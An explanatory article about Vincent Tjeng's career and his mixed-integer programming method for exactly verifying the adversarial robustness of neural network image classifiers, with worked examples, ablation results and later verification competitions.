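# Vincent Tjeng and exact neural network verification at MIT

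## Tjeng's career and the problem he worked on

Vincent Tjeng is an engineer, trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose published research concerns neural network verification, which means proving mathematically how a neural network behaves across a whole range of inputs instead of testing it on a sample. He worked on determining whether any small change to the pixels of a correctly labelled picture can make an image classifier choose a wrong label. Tjeng turns this question into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and uses a general-purpose solver to answer it. He developed this approach in a 2017 preprint with the roboticist Russ Tedrake and in two 2019 papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. He also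 publishes MIPVerify, an open-source program that implements the method.

### Education and work

According to his personal web page, *More About Me*, Tjeng received a B.S. in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT in 2017 and a Master of Engineering in 2018, with a concentration in artificial intelligence. Tedrake advised his master's thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks with mixed integer programming* (Tjeng, 2018), which shares its title and main results with the first of the ICLR papers. On the Robot Locomotion Group's *Russ Tedrake* page, Tedrake describes an interest in links between mechanics and optimisation theory that allow formal analysis of complex machines. The thesis takes a similar approach to neural networks, using an optimisation solver to prove things about them.

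The alumni list on the Robot Locomotion Group's *Group Members* page still lists Tjeng as "Now at Cruise", the self-driving car company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, but Tjeng writes that he is "currently at Google DeepMind" and that he spent more than two years at Cruise before Google. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and combine Cruise's technical teams with its own (Fortune, 2024). Two months later GM began laying off roughly half of the remaining staff, according to NBC New York's *GM cuts 50% of Cruise staff after ending robotaxi business*. TTNews' *GM’s Cruise to Slash 1,000 Jobs as Robotaxi Service Shutters* put the cut at about 1,000 positions, with GM absorbing the remaining operations. The alumni list includes people who graduated in 2025, so someone has edited it since GM's announcement, but it still places both Tjeng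 and another former member, Mark Tobenkin, at Cruise.

*More About Me* is undated, so Tjeng may have left DeepMind since he last edited it. He gives neither his job title nor the subject of his work there. At Cruise, he worked on simulation infrastructure. He mentions a system for specifying changes to the format of car data, dashboards of simulation results, and deleting more than a million lines of dead code. This was software engineering, quite different from his verification research at MIT. Before Cruise, he interned at Palantir, Benchling and Jane Street.

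### MIPVerify

MIPVerify is a package for the Julia programming language. Given a trained network and an input, it either finds the closest adversarial example (a slightly changed input that the network misclassifies) or proves that none exists within a bounded family of changes. It handles networks whose output is made of straight-line pieces. The most common building block of such networks is the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. MIPVerify passes the optimisation to a separate solver. Its documentation recommends Gurobi, which requires a licence but is free for academics, or HiGHS.

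Tjeng hosts the code under his own GitHub account. The copy of the repository at nbviewer's *MIPVerify.jl* has 24 version tags, the newest of which is v0.5.4. Several branches have names beginning with "ablation", the usual term for experiments that switch off one component of a method to see how much it contributed. Ecosyste.ms' *MIPVerify*, a snapshot from about 2024, lists the permissive MIT licence, 273 commits by six people, and a release two months before it, so someone was still maintaining the package about six years after the thesis.

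Other software makes little direct use of the MIPVerify code. The package-statistics page *MIPVerify* shows no registered Julia package that depends on it. The method has spread more widely than the code. In January 2019 a Stanford group released NeuralVerification.jl, a library with its own implementations of published verification methods, and Synced (2019) listed MIPVerify among those methods.

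### Co-authors and public views

Tedrake is a professor at MIT and a senior vice president at the Toyota Research Institute. Kai Xiao, who co-wrote both ICLR papers, is not on Tedrake's alumni list because Xiao was a doctoral student in Aleksander Madry's MIT laboratory instead. Xiao now works at OpenAI. The bibliography *Kai Yuanqing Xiao* lists a 2022 thesis on the robustness of machine learning models and an October 2025 joint paper on attacks that get past the defences of large language models, a similar problem in newer systems. Madry, who directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning in 2023, and Nur Muhammad Shafiullah joined Tjeng and Xiao on the second ICLR paper.

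Tedrake's alumni list also includes Zico Kolter, a former postdoc now on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon, and Jacob Steinhardt, a former undergraduate researcher. Each later helped develop rival methods for proving robustness.

A short search found no public statement by Tjeng on AI alignment, risk or governance, and his personal page does not mention these topics. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) when it had 1,134 entries. The copy includes Kai Xiao of OpenAI but not Tjeng. Because 267 of those people signed anonymously and others signed later, his absence from the copy does not indicate his opinion.

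The papers state a more practical motive, which can be attributed to him. In *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng and Tedrake (2017) worry that adversarial examples make it hard to guarantee performance in "safety-critical applications such as autonomous cars". Some funders connected this kind of research with larger risks. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million over three years for Madry's work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", under its programme on advanced AI. The grant is evidence of the funder's view, and perhaps of Madry's, but weak evidence of Tjeng's.

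### Why attacks cannot prove safety

Take an image x whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the most that any single pixel may change. The network is robust at x if it gives the correct label the highest score for every image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

A verifier has to determine whether that holds. It can also look for the smallest change that breaks the classification, which answers the question for every ε at once. An image from MNIST, the standard test set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the allowed images fill a box in 784 dimensions, and there are too many to check one at a time.

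Researchers therefore usually search the box with an attack. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It finds the direction of pixel change that most increases the network's error, takes a small step that way, moves any pixel that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats. If PGD finds a misclassified image, the network is not robust there, but if it finds none, it may have reached a local maximum of the error and missed a misclassified image elsewhere in the box.

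Many defences had already failed by 2017. Tjeng and Tedrake observe that new attacks often soon defeated both specially trained networks and schemes for detecting adversarial inputs. One attack they cite artificially shrinks the numbers that enter the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns scores into probabilities. When those numbers are very large, the softmax saturates and the gradient almost vanishes, so the network looks robust only because a gradient-based attack has nothing to follow. On every network in the comparison, Tjeng's verifier later found adversarial examples that a strong gradient-based attack had missed.

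### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier instead tries to prove that the box contains no adversarial example. An incomplete verifier uses conservative approximations, so it is fast and its proofs are sound, but it leaves some inputs undecided. Given enough time, a complete (or exact) verifier either proves the input robust or produces an adversarial example.

Suppose an attack makes a network misclassify 30 of 1,000 test images, and an incomplete verifier proves 900 others robust. The adversarial error, meaning the share of images that the network misclassifies under some allowed change, then lies between 3% and 10%. Each of the remaining 70 images might be vulnerable, or it might be robust, with the verifier's approximation too coarse to prove it. Better attacks raise the lower bound, better approximations reduce the upper bound, and a complete verifier can make the two equal.

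The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. If its state is the same for every image in the box, the ReLU is stable and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. An unstable ReLU is on for some allowed images and off for others. A mixed-integer program gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear, which solvers handle easily. With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of values, and branch and bound is the standard way to avoid trying them all.

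A toy network illustrates the problem. Its single input can change by t, which ranges from −1 to 1. The network has two ReLUs, a = max(t, 0) and b = max(t − 0.5, 0), and the correct label's score exceeds the only other label's by a margin of 0.6 − a + 2b. The network is robust if this margin stays above zero for every t in the range. It does, because the margin is smallest at t = 0.5, where it is 0.1. A verifier has to prove this without being given the worst case.

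- Interval arithmetic, the crudest method, bounds each unit separately. It finds that a is at most 1 and b at least 0, so the margin is at least −0.4. That settles nothing.
- A linear relaxation lets the on/off variables take fractional values. In effect it replaces the bent line of each ReLU with the triangle around it, so that a may be as large as (t + 1)/2. The lowest margin is now −0.15. This is closer to the truth, and still no proof.
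- Branching on a splits the problem in two. If a is off, then t ≤ 0, both units give zero, and the margin is 0.6. If a is on, then a equals t exactly, and the relaxation puts the margin at 0.1 or more. Both are positive, which completes the proof.

The solver never had to branch on b. It saves work the same way in a real network. Whenever the relaxation settles a case, the solver discards every combination of switches inside it. An incomplete verifier would have stopped at the second step. Tjeng and Tedrake note that the first bound their solver computes, before any branching, is exactly the one that Kolter's incomplete linear-programming method gives. Tighter bounds at the start therefore mean less branching later, and much of Tjeng's subsequent work went into getting them.

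### Reluplex and the hardness of the problem

The leading complete verifier in 2017 was Reluplex, developed by Guy Katz and four colleagues. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, by allowing ReLU conditions to be violated temporarily while it searches for a solution. It then repairs the violations one by one and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when the repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues tested it on networks of 300 ReLUs each, built for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

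They also proved that the underlying problem, deciding whether some input within given linear limits drives a ReLU network to an output within given linear limits, is NP-complete. The problem is in the class NP because a proposed adversarial example can be checked quickly by running the network on it. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because one can build a ReLU network that imitates any logical formula, so that finding the right input amounts to satisfying the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. The theorem concerns only the worst case and does not establish how slow that case has to be. It also leaves open how long a solver needs for a particular digit and a particular trained network, which is where Tjeng saw room for improvement.

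There was plenty of room for a faster method. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had used Reluplex to find the nearest adversarial example to an image. Reluplex can only determine whether an adversarial example exists within a chosen distance, so they had to run it repeatedly with different distances. Katz told Tjeng and Tedrake that the median time was two to three days for a network with just 72 hidden units.

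## The 2017 preprint with Tedrake

On 20 November 2017 Tjeng and Tedrake posted the first version of *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Kai Xiao joined for a later revision, which changed the title and the experiments. The first version had a narrower aim than the published paper. Tjeng and Tedrake wanted to replace the repeated Reluplex calls used by Carlini's group with a single optimisation that would find the closest adversarial example to an image and prove that nothing closer fools the network.

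### One optimisation instead of many

The distance to the closest adversarial example is worth knowing because no future attack can improve on it. If an attack does worse against a defended network, the defence may have helped or the attack may have missed closer examples. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, used exact distances to distinguish these cases. They trained a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, then trained a second version on adversarial examples as a defence. On the 35 cases that Reluplex could finish for both networks, the defence raised the average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, measured as the largest change to any one pixel, but in 7 of them the closest adversarial example was nearer in the defended network.

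They used binary search to find each distance. An attack supplied a first adversarial example at some distance D, and Reluplex then checked whether another existed within D/2. They kept the lower half of the range if one did and the upper half if not, and repeated the check until the range was no wider than 0.001. Each call to Reluplex is a separate instance of an NP-complete problem, and the search takes six calls from their average starting distance of 0.063 on the ordinary network. When they measured distance as the sum of all the pixel changes (the L1 distance), the average starting distance was about 7.55, which takes thirteen calls.

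In a mixed-integer program, the solver can minimise the distance itself. During branch and bound, it tracks the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far and a distance below which it has proved that none exist. It finishes when the two distances meet. MIPVerify's *interpreting the output of find adversarial example*, an early tutorial notebook, has a small case in which the solver must change a handwritten 7 so that the network classifies it as a 9. The program has 3,256 variables and 3,385 linear constraints. Gurobi took 5.6 seconds, and both distances were 3.17.

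In the altered image, the network's scores for 7 and 9 are exactly equal, at 3.49. The program requires only that the target label score at least as high as every other label, so the closest image that satisfies this normally lies on the boundary between the two labels. A user who wants a clear misclassification can require a margin, as MIPVerify's *Single Image* describes.

The distance must also be linear, but absolute values are not. The usual trick is to give each pixel i an extra variable dᵢ, with dᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ − xᵢ and dᵢ ≥ xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and to minimise the sum of the dᵢ. Minimising pushes each dᵢ down until it equals the size of the change. If the distance is instead the largest change to any pixel, one shared variable is enough. Neither version needs a new 0/1 variable. With Reluplex, Carlini and colleagues had to write each absolute value as a ReLU, which added 784 ReLUs to a network that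 had only 72.

### Encoding a ReLU

The network's own ReLUs do need 0/1 variables. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y = max(x, 0), and x is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The linear constraints y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 hold for every input and stop y from being too small. Stopping y from being too large is harder, because its upper limit is x when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off.

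Let a be 1 for on and 0 for off. Each upper limit then needs an allowance that makes it harmless in the wrong state. When the ReLU is off, y is 0 while x may be as low as l, so the limit y ≤ x needs an allowance of −l. When the ReLU is on, y may be as high as u, so the limit y ≤ 0 needs an allowance of u. That gives the whole encoding:

y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0, with a equal to 0 or 1.

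With l = −2 and u = 3, the upper limits become y ≤ x + 2(1 − a) and y ≤ 3a.

- At x = 1, setting a = 0 would require y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1 at once. Only a = 1 is possible, and it leaves y between 1 and 1.
- At x = −1, setting a = 1 would require y ≤ −1 and y ≥ 0. Only a = 0 is possible, and it gives y = 0.

The four inequalities exactly reproduce the ReLU as long as a is a whole number, but the solver's initial relaxation allows a to be fractional.

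At x = 0 the true output is 0. If a can be fractional, the limits are y ≤ 2(1 − a) and y ≤ 3a, which cross at a = 0.4, so y can reach 1.2. If the bounds on x were −10 and 10 instead, the limits would be y ≤ 10(1 − a) and y ≤ 10a, and y could reach 5 at a = 0.5, an error more than four times as large for the same ReLU and input.

In general, the relaxed output can go as high as u(x − l)/(u − l), the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) that forms the top edge of the triangle from the toy network earlier. Looser bounds stretch the triangle. They also loosen the next layer's bounds, because that layer multiplies the inflated outputs by its weights and adds them up. Tight bounds sometimes put l at or above 0, or u at or below 0, and then the ReLU is stable and needs no relaxation.

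Alessio Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti had already written ReLUs this way in June 2017. Tjeng notes that their program, like some others, used a single symmetric bound M, the larger of −l and u, in place of l and u. In the example above M is 3, and the relaxed output at x = 0 rises from 1.2 to 1.5. That is a small loss for one unit. The bigger problem is that a range from −M to M always includes zero, so every ReLU is treated as unstable and gets its own 0/1 variable.

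The same idea extends to max-pooling, a common layer that passes on the largest of several inputs. Each input gets a 0/1 variable, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1. If one input's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the first can never be the largest, so the verifier can drop it before solving.

### Solve times

Tjeng and Tedrake tested the method on two small MNIST networks, with 90 solves on each. The median solve time was 17.2 seconds on one network and 1,115.9 seconds, or about 19 minutes, on the other. The longest solve took 39,293.8 seconds, or nearly eleven hours. Solve times for exact methods tend to vary this widely because nobody can predict how many branches an image will need.

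By comparison, Katz reported a median of two to three days for the Reluplex search. If that figure is accurate, the slower of Tjeng's medians is about 150 to 230 times shorter, and even his longest solve took less than 12 hours. But the figure came from a personal communication, and the results table that Carlini and colleagues published gives only the number of searches that finished, without times. On the ordinary network, only 38 of 90 searches finished when distance was measured by the largest pixel change, and only 6 of 90 finished with the L1 distance.

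Those counts make the median hard to interpret. If it covers only the searches that finished, it leaves out the hardest cases and makes Reluplex look faster than it was. It may also include times from the adversarially trained network, where Reluplex finished 81 and 64 of the 90 searches, and so partly reflect an easier problem. Networks of identical size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, so times from different networks can't support an exact ratio. The software also differed in maturity, since MIPVerify uses a mature commercial solver, while Carlini's group ran a proof-of-concept implementation of Reluplex.

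None of this makes the ranking likely to be wrong. A factor of more than a hundred leaves a lot of room for error, and the revised paper, which used the same networks and images as published Reluplex timings, reported a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude. The 2017 numbers support the claim that the new method was much faster on small networks, but not any particular multiple. Later readers accepted the broad claim. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* lists Tjeng's preprint among the works that made the exact search more efficient, though it adds no measurements.

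### Blurred digits

In the other half of the preprint, Tjeng and Tedrake looked for adversarial examples among blurred versions of the image, since real cameras produce blur. They were responding to a common objection that adversarial examples hardly matter in practice, because hundreds of pixels do not naturally each change in just the wrong direction.

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using a small grid of weights called a kernel, here 5×5. The original image is known, so each blurred pixel is a sum of known brightness values multiplied by unknown weights. This sum is linear, so it fits well in the mixed-integer program. The solver searches over 25 weights instead of 784 pixel changes. Everything after the first layer stays the same.

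The tutorial notebook runs this search on the same 7, again with 9 as the target. The kernel that MIPVerify returns has only four weights above zero: 0.35 at the centre, and 0.10, 0.26 and 0.30 in the two rows below it. Allowing for rounding, they add up to 1, as in any average. The resulting image looks more like a few overlapping, slightly shifted copies of the digit than an out-of-focus one.

In the main experiment, Tjeng and Tedrake tried to blur each of 500 images into each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 4,500 pairs of image and target label. This was possible for 1,915 pairs (42.6%) on one network and 2,100 (46.7%) on the other. For the rest, the solver proved that no 5×5 blur would produce the target label. Pixel changes of unlimited size, by contrast, can always turn a 3 into a 7, so the only question is how large the change must be.

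Only a few images were robust to every such blur, meaning that none of the nine wrong labels was reachable. On average, about four wrong labels were reachable per image, and a single one is enough to break robustness. Nearly every image could therefore be vulnerable even though more than half of the wrong labels were unreachable.

The pattern was also lopsided, since every 1 in the sample could be blurred into an 8, but only one of the fifty 8s could be blurred into a 1. A plausible explanation is that blurring spreads bright pixels outwards. It can thicken a thin stroke into a smudge that the network may well classify as an 8, but averaging shifted copies of an 8 can't narrow its two loops into a single line.

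Judging by the kernels, I think this only partly answers the objection about realism, because they range far beyond what a lens does.

A kernel with all its weight in one corner shifts the digit two pixels horizontally and two vertically without blurring it. Other kernels produce double images. The search also didn't limit the strength of the blur, and a heavy enough blur can make a digit ambiguous to a person too. The 42.6% and 46.7% are therefore not failure rates for ordinary camera blur. The same breadth makes the proofs of robustness stronger, because a proof that covers every kernel in the family also covers the realistic ones of that size.

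The published paper leaves out the blur experiment. Its discussion still mentions that the verifier can handle this kind of averaging, called convolution, on the input image, and calls for better definitions of which images count as similar. The software kept more of the original design. MIPVerify still looks for the closest adversarial example by default, measures closeness by L1 distance, and lets the user choose the family of changes to search.

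Lomuscio later returned to the question with more realistic kernels. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio start from standard kernels for camera shake, box blur and sharpening and vary the strength of each, so a proof covers a recognisable effect up to a stated strength.

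## The verifier paper with Xiao and Tedrake

In the preprint, Tjeng and Tedrake measured how far an image was from its closest adversarial example. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake kept that task in the ICLR 2019 paper to compare verifiers, but in most experiments they fixed ε and computed the adversarial error over a whole test set. This required checking whether each of thousands of images per network had an adversarial example within ε, so much of the paper is about speed.

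Xiao joined between the preprint and the ICLR paper. The 2018 thesis doesn't narrow the date, because Tjeng is its only author. The thesis abstract already mentions the new method of computing bounds, so the main difference from the ICLR paper is scale. In the abstract, Tjeng claims to verify convolutional networks with "an order of magnitude more ReLUs" than any complete verifier had handled. In the ICLR paper the increase is several orders of magnitude, because it includes a residual network (one with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers) of more than 100,000 ReLUs.

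### Progressive bounds tightening

The ReLU encoding needs a lower and an upper limit on each ReLU's input. The verifier computes these limits before the main solve and can do so in two ways.

Interval arithmetic uses only the limits on the previous layer. To find a unit's lowest possible input, it pairs each positive weight with the lower limit of the unit it multiplies and each negative weight with the upper limit. A whole layer takes a few matrix multiplications, but the method treats the previous layer's units as if they varied independently.

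Suppose two units, p and q, both output the brightness t of the same pixel, which ranges from 0 to 1, and a later ReLU receives 2.8p − 0.7q + 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5, by taking p = 0 and q = 1, and an upper bound of 3, by taking p = 1 and q = 0. Neither combination can occur, because p and q are always equal.

Linear programming accounts for such connections. The solver minimises and then maximises the ReLU's input over all the earlier layers, replacing each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation. In the example the input is really 2.1t + 0.2, so its limits are 0.2 and 2.3. The drawback is that each ReLU requires two linear programs, and a network may have thousands of ReLUs.

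Progressive bounds tightening uses the expensive method only where it could still change the encoding. For this ReLU it goes as follows.

1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 3. A limit of 0 or less would have proved the ReLU always off.
2. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −0.5. A limit of 0 or more would have proved it always on.
3. Linear programming lowers the upper limit to 2.3, which still settles nothing.
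4. Linear programming raises the lower limit to 0.2. The ReLU is always on, so its output equals its input and it needs no 0/1 variable.

If step 2 had given 0.1, the procedure would have stopped there, because a stable ReLU has the same encoding however precise its limits are. If step 4 had given −0.1, the ReLU would still have needed its 0/1 variable, but with a smaller triangle than before. In the first layer the verifier uses only interval arithmetic, because pixels vary independently and the interval limits are already the best possible.

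Solving a full mixed-integer program for every limit would give the tightest answer, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs in earlier layers. Tjeng and his co-authors stopped at linear programming in their experiments. They note that faster methods of intermediate precision would fit between the two steps.

### Restricting the region and ruling out labels

The limits also depend on the range of images they cover. Tjeng's verifier computes them separately for each test image, using only the small box around it. It could instead compute one set of limits covering all possible images, with each pixel anywhere from 0 to 1, and reuse it for the whole test set. A ReLU that responds to a stroke in the top left corner may be on for some digits and off for others, but off for every image within 0.1 of one particular 7.

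The verifier can also rule out labels, just as it drops inputs from max-pooling. Suppose the score for 3 stays below −1 everywhere in the box, while the score for the correct label, 7, stays above 2. No allowed change can then make the network label the image a 3, so the verifier drops that label before solving. On the network in the ablation below, it dropped an average of 6.57 of the ten labels per image.

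### The ablation

Tjeng and his co-authors removed one optimisation at a time and measured the average time per image. They set ε to 0.1 and used a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs that Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had trained to be provably robust. "Asymmetric bounds" means separate lower and upper limits in the ReLU encoding, instead of a single symmetric bound M.

| Version | Finding limits (s) | Main solve (s) | Total (s) | Timed out |
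|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 0% |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 0% |
| No restricted region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 0.47% |
| No asymmetric bounds | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 3.00% |

Progressive tightening, the paper's main new algorithm, makes the smallest difference. It roughly halves the time spent finding limits and leaves the main solve time almost unchanged, as expected, because it skips only unnecessary work. Without the restricted region, the main solve takes about 700 times as long. Finding the limits takes less time per image, because the verifier computes them once and reuses them, but the table leaves out the 3,593 seconds which that computation took.

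The last row is the most extreme and the hardest to interpret. About 97% of the run time goes to finding limits, probably because every ReLU now counts as unstable, so each linear program has to include thousands of loose triangle relaxations.

Four other groups had built verifiers on mixed-integer programming, but none had released its code, so the ablation also serves as an indirect comparison with them. None used progressive tightening or the restricted region, and only Matteo Fischetti and Jason Jo used asymmetric bounds. Tjeng and his co-authors therefore expected their verifier to be at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's and several orders of magnitude faster than the other three. The direction is convincing, but the factor of 1,300 between the first and last rows does not measure the speed of any other group's program. Souradeep Dutta and colleagues, for instance, found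 their limits by interval arithmetic, so their verifier would not have spent 4,465 seconds on linear programs, but it would have started the main solve with looser limits.

The comparison with Reluplex is also indirect, because the Reluplex times are averages that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues had published for two MNIST networks with 20 units in each hidden layer. Different computers may account for some of the speedup, but hardly for a factor of a hundred.

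On the same small networks, they compared the distances that incomplete verifiers could prove safe with the true distance to the closest adversarial example. Measured by the largest pixel change, the best distance any of these verifiers could prove was less than half the true one. If a network was robust up to ε = 0.1, the verifiers would have proved it robust only up to a value below 0.05.

### Exact adversarial error

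On Kolter and Wong's network at ε = 0.1, the verifier determined whether each image in the MNIST test set had an adversarial example, giving an adversarial error of exactly 4.38%. PGD had found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier upper bound, from an incomplete verifier, was 5.82%. In a test set of 10,000 images, PGD had therefore missed 27 vulnerable ones, and the incomplete verifier had failed to prove the robustness of 144 robust ones. Tjeng and his co-authors say they were the first to determine the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier at this ε. The run took about ten hours on eight processors.

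PGD did worse as ε grew. On a network with the same architecture, trained for ε = 0.4, it found adversarial examples for 39.22% of images, though 48.98% had them, so it missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images. In most of the images it missed, the closest adversarial example was only just within ε. Tjeng and his co-authors conclude that someone could train a network to have its adversarial examples just within ε, and it would look robust when tested with PGD without being so.

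The largest network was a residual classifier for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 ReLUs. At ε = 8/255, the verifier bounded its adversarial error between 77.29% and 77.60%, with 0.31% of images reaching the 20-minute time limit. Those bounds are tight for a network of that size, but the network was a poor classifier, mislabelling 72.93% of the unperturbed test images. On average, 89% of its ReLUs were always on within the box of allowed perturbations, which makes most of the network linear there.

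Tjeng's verifier could only place the adversarial error of one much smaller network between 14.36% and 30.81%. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang had trained this network, an MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, using their own method for provable robustness. The new upper bound improved on the earlier one of 34.77%, but the solver ran out of time on about one image in six. Raghunathan's incomplete verifier had proved 372 of those images robust. Combining the two sets of proofs would lower the upper bound to about 27.1%, so the slower, complete method did not make the incomplete one redundant on this network.

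The exact figures also relied on a good commercial solver. With Gurobi, the verifier settled every image on Kolter and Wong's network. With the open-source solver Cbc, it could only place the adversarial error between 4.30% and 4.82%. With GLPK, another free solver, the range was 3.50% to 7.30%, with a weaker lower bound than PGD's and a weaker upper bound than the earlier incomplete verifier's.

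### What makes a network slow to verify

The number of ReLUs in a network is a poor predictor of how long verification takes. Kolter and Wong's network took 3.52 seconds per image, while a second network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples from PGD, took 135.74 seconds. The first averaged 121 unstable ReLUs per image and the second averaged 546.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels ruled out | Seconds per image |
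|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Kolter and Wong's training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 |
| MNIST, same architecture, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 |
| MNIST, larger, same training as the first | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 |
| MNIST, Raghunathan's training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 15.23 |

Tjeng and his co-authors report that verification time rises with the number of unstable ReLUs and falls with the number of labels ruled out. Comparing the first two networks can't separate the two effects, because the slower network has both more unstable ReLUs and fewer labels ruled out.

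The last two rows suggest that the labels matter a good deal. The residual network has more than six times as many unstable ReLUs as Raghunathan's but takes about a twentieth of the time to verify. An unstable ReLU adds little time if the solver never has to branch on it. On Kolter and Wong's network, the solver settled more than 95% of images without branching. On Raghunathan's network, the verifier could not rule out any labels in advance, and the median image needed 39 branch-and-bound steps. Unstable ReLUs therefore make a long search possible, but its actual length depends on how clearly the initial bounds separate the correct label from the others.

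Training affects both quantities, which gave Tjeng and his co-authors the idea of training networks to have more stable ReLUs. The second ICLR paper develops this idea.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but both Gurobi and the network round their calculations, and the network's rounding varies with the software and the chip. If the correct label's score is ahead by less than the accumulated rounding error, the verifier can "prove" an image robust even though the running network misclassifies some image in the box.

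Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen with MIPVerify. They took MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that the verifier had proved robust, adjusted their brightness until the proof only just held, and looked for misclassified images nearby. They tested 320 cases across five standard ways of running the same network and found them in 82, including at least one case for each of the five.

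The quarter applies to images that Jia and Rinard had deliberately moved to the edge of what MIPVerify would accept. Ordinary test images will rarely be that close, so rounding is unlikely to change the 4.38% by much. Anyone can confirm the adversarial examples behind that number by running the network, but the proofs for the remaining images have no such check. The objection is much stronger when somebody is trying to fool the verifier, particularly if they also supply the network, because they can then design it to magnify tiny errors.

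Jia and Rinard reject the obvious fix of leaving a margin, such as proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin exceeds the error. Solvers that use exact fractions would avoid rounding in the proof, but they are probably too slow, and the running network would still round. Jia and Rinard see more promise in two other approaches. One is to use solvers that always round in the cautious direction, although the resulting proof holds only for a particular way of running the network. The other is to restrict networks to coarse values that rounding errors cannot change.

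Developers have since adopted some of this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that PyRAT, which finished third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organisers also tightened their rules. Previously they allowed a small tolerance, so one program could earn points for proving a property and another for refuting it. Now, when the organisers run the network themselves, a counterexample must meet the original conditions exactly to count against another program's proof. A false proof can still score if no rival refutes it, and the organisers aim eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

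### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 rankings, which the organisers presented in Lisbon in July, cover 13 programs and 30 benchmarks.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won the competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Like Tjeng's verifier, it uses branch and bound, but it finds its limits by passing linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor, which is much faster than solving a linear program for each ReLU. Ladner and colleagues note that the best programs in 2025 worked the same way. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses the mixed-integer formulation from Tjeng's ICLR paper, but with its own tighter limits.

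Vibecheck came a close second, solving 3,108 problems, and the organisers marked none of its answers wrong. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its methods also include a mixed-integer solver.

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz's group used to test Reluplex are now easy to verify. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). But some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, so the size of the network overstates the difficulty. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where every pixel may change, α,β-CROWN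 solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet problems, which use larger images.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties on them. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200, which may be a real advance, but this benchmark is bad for detecting false proofs because its designers removed the images for which an attack found an adversarial example. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. For text, the competition uses a classifier with 128 hidden units that takes a language model's numerical summary of a sentence as input, so the proofs do not cover the language model itself.

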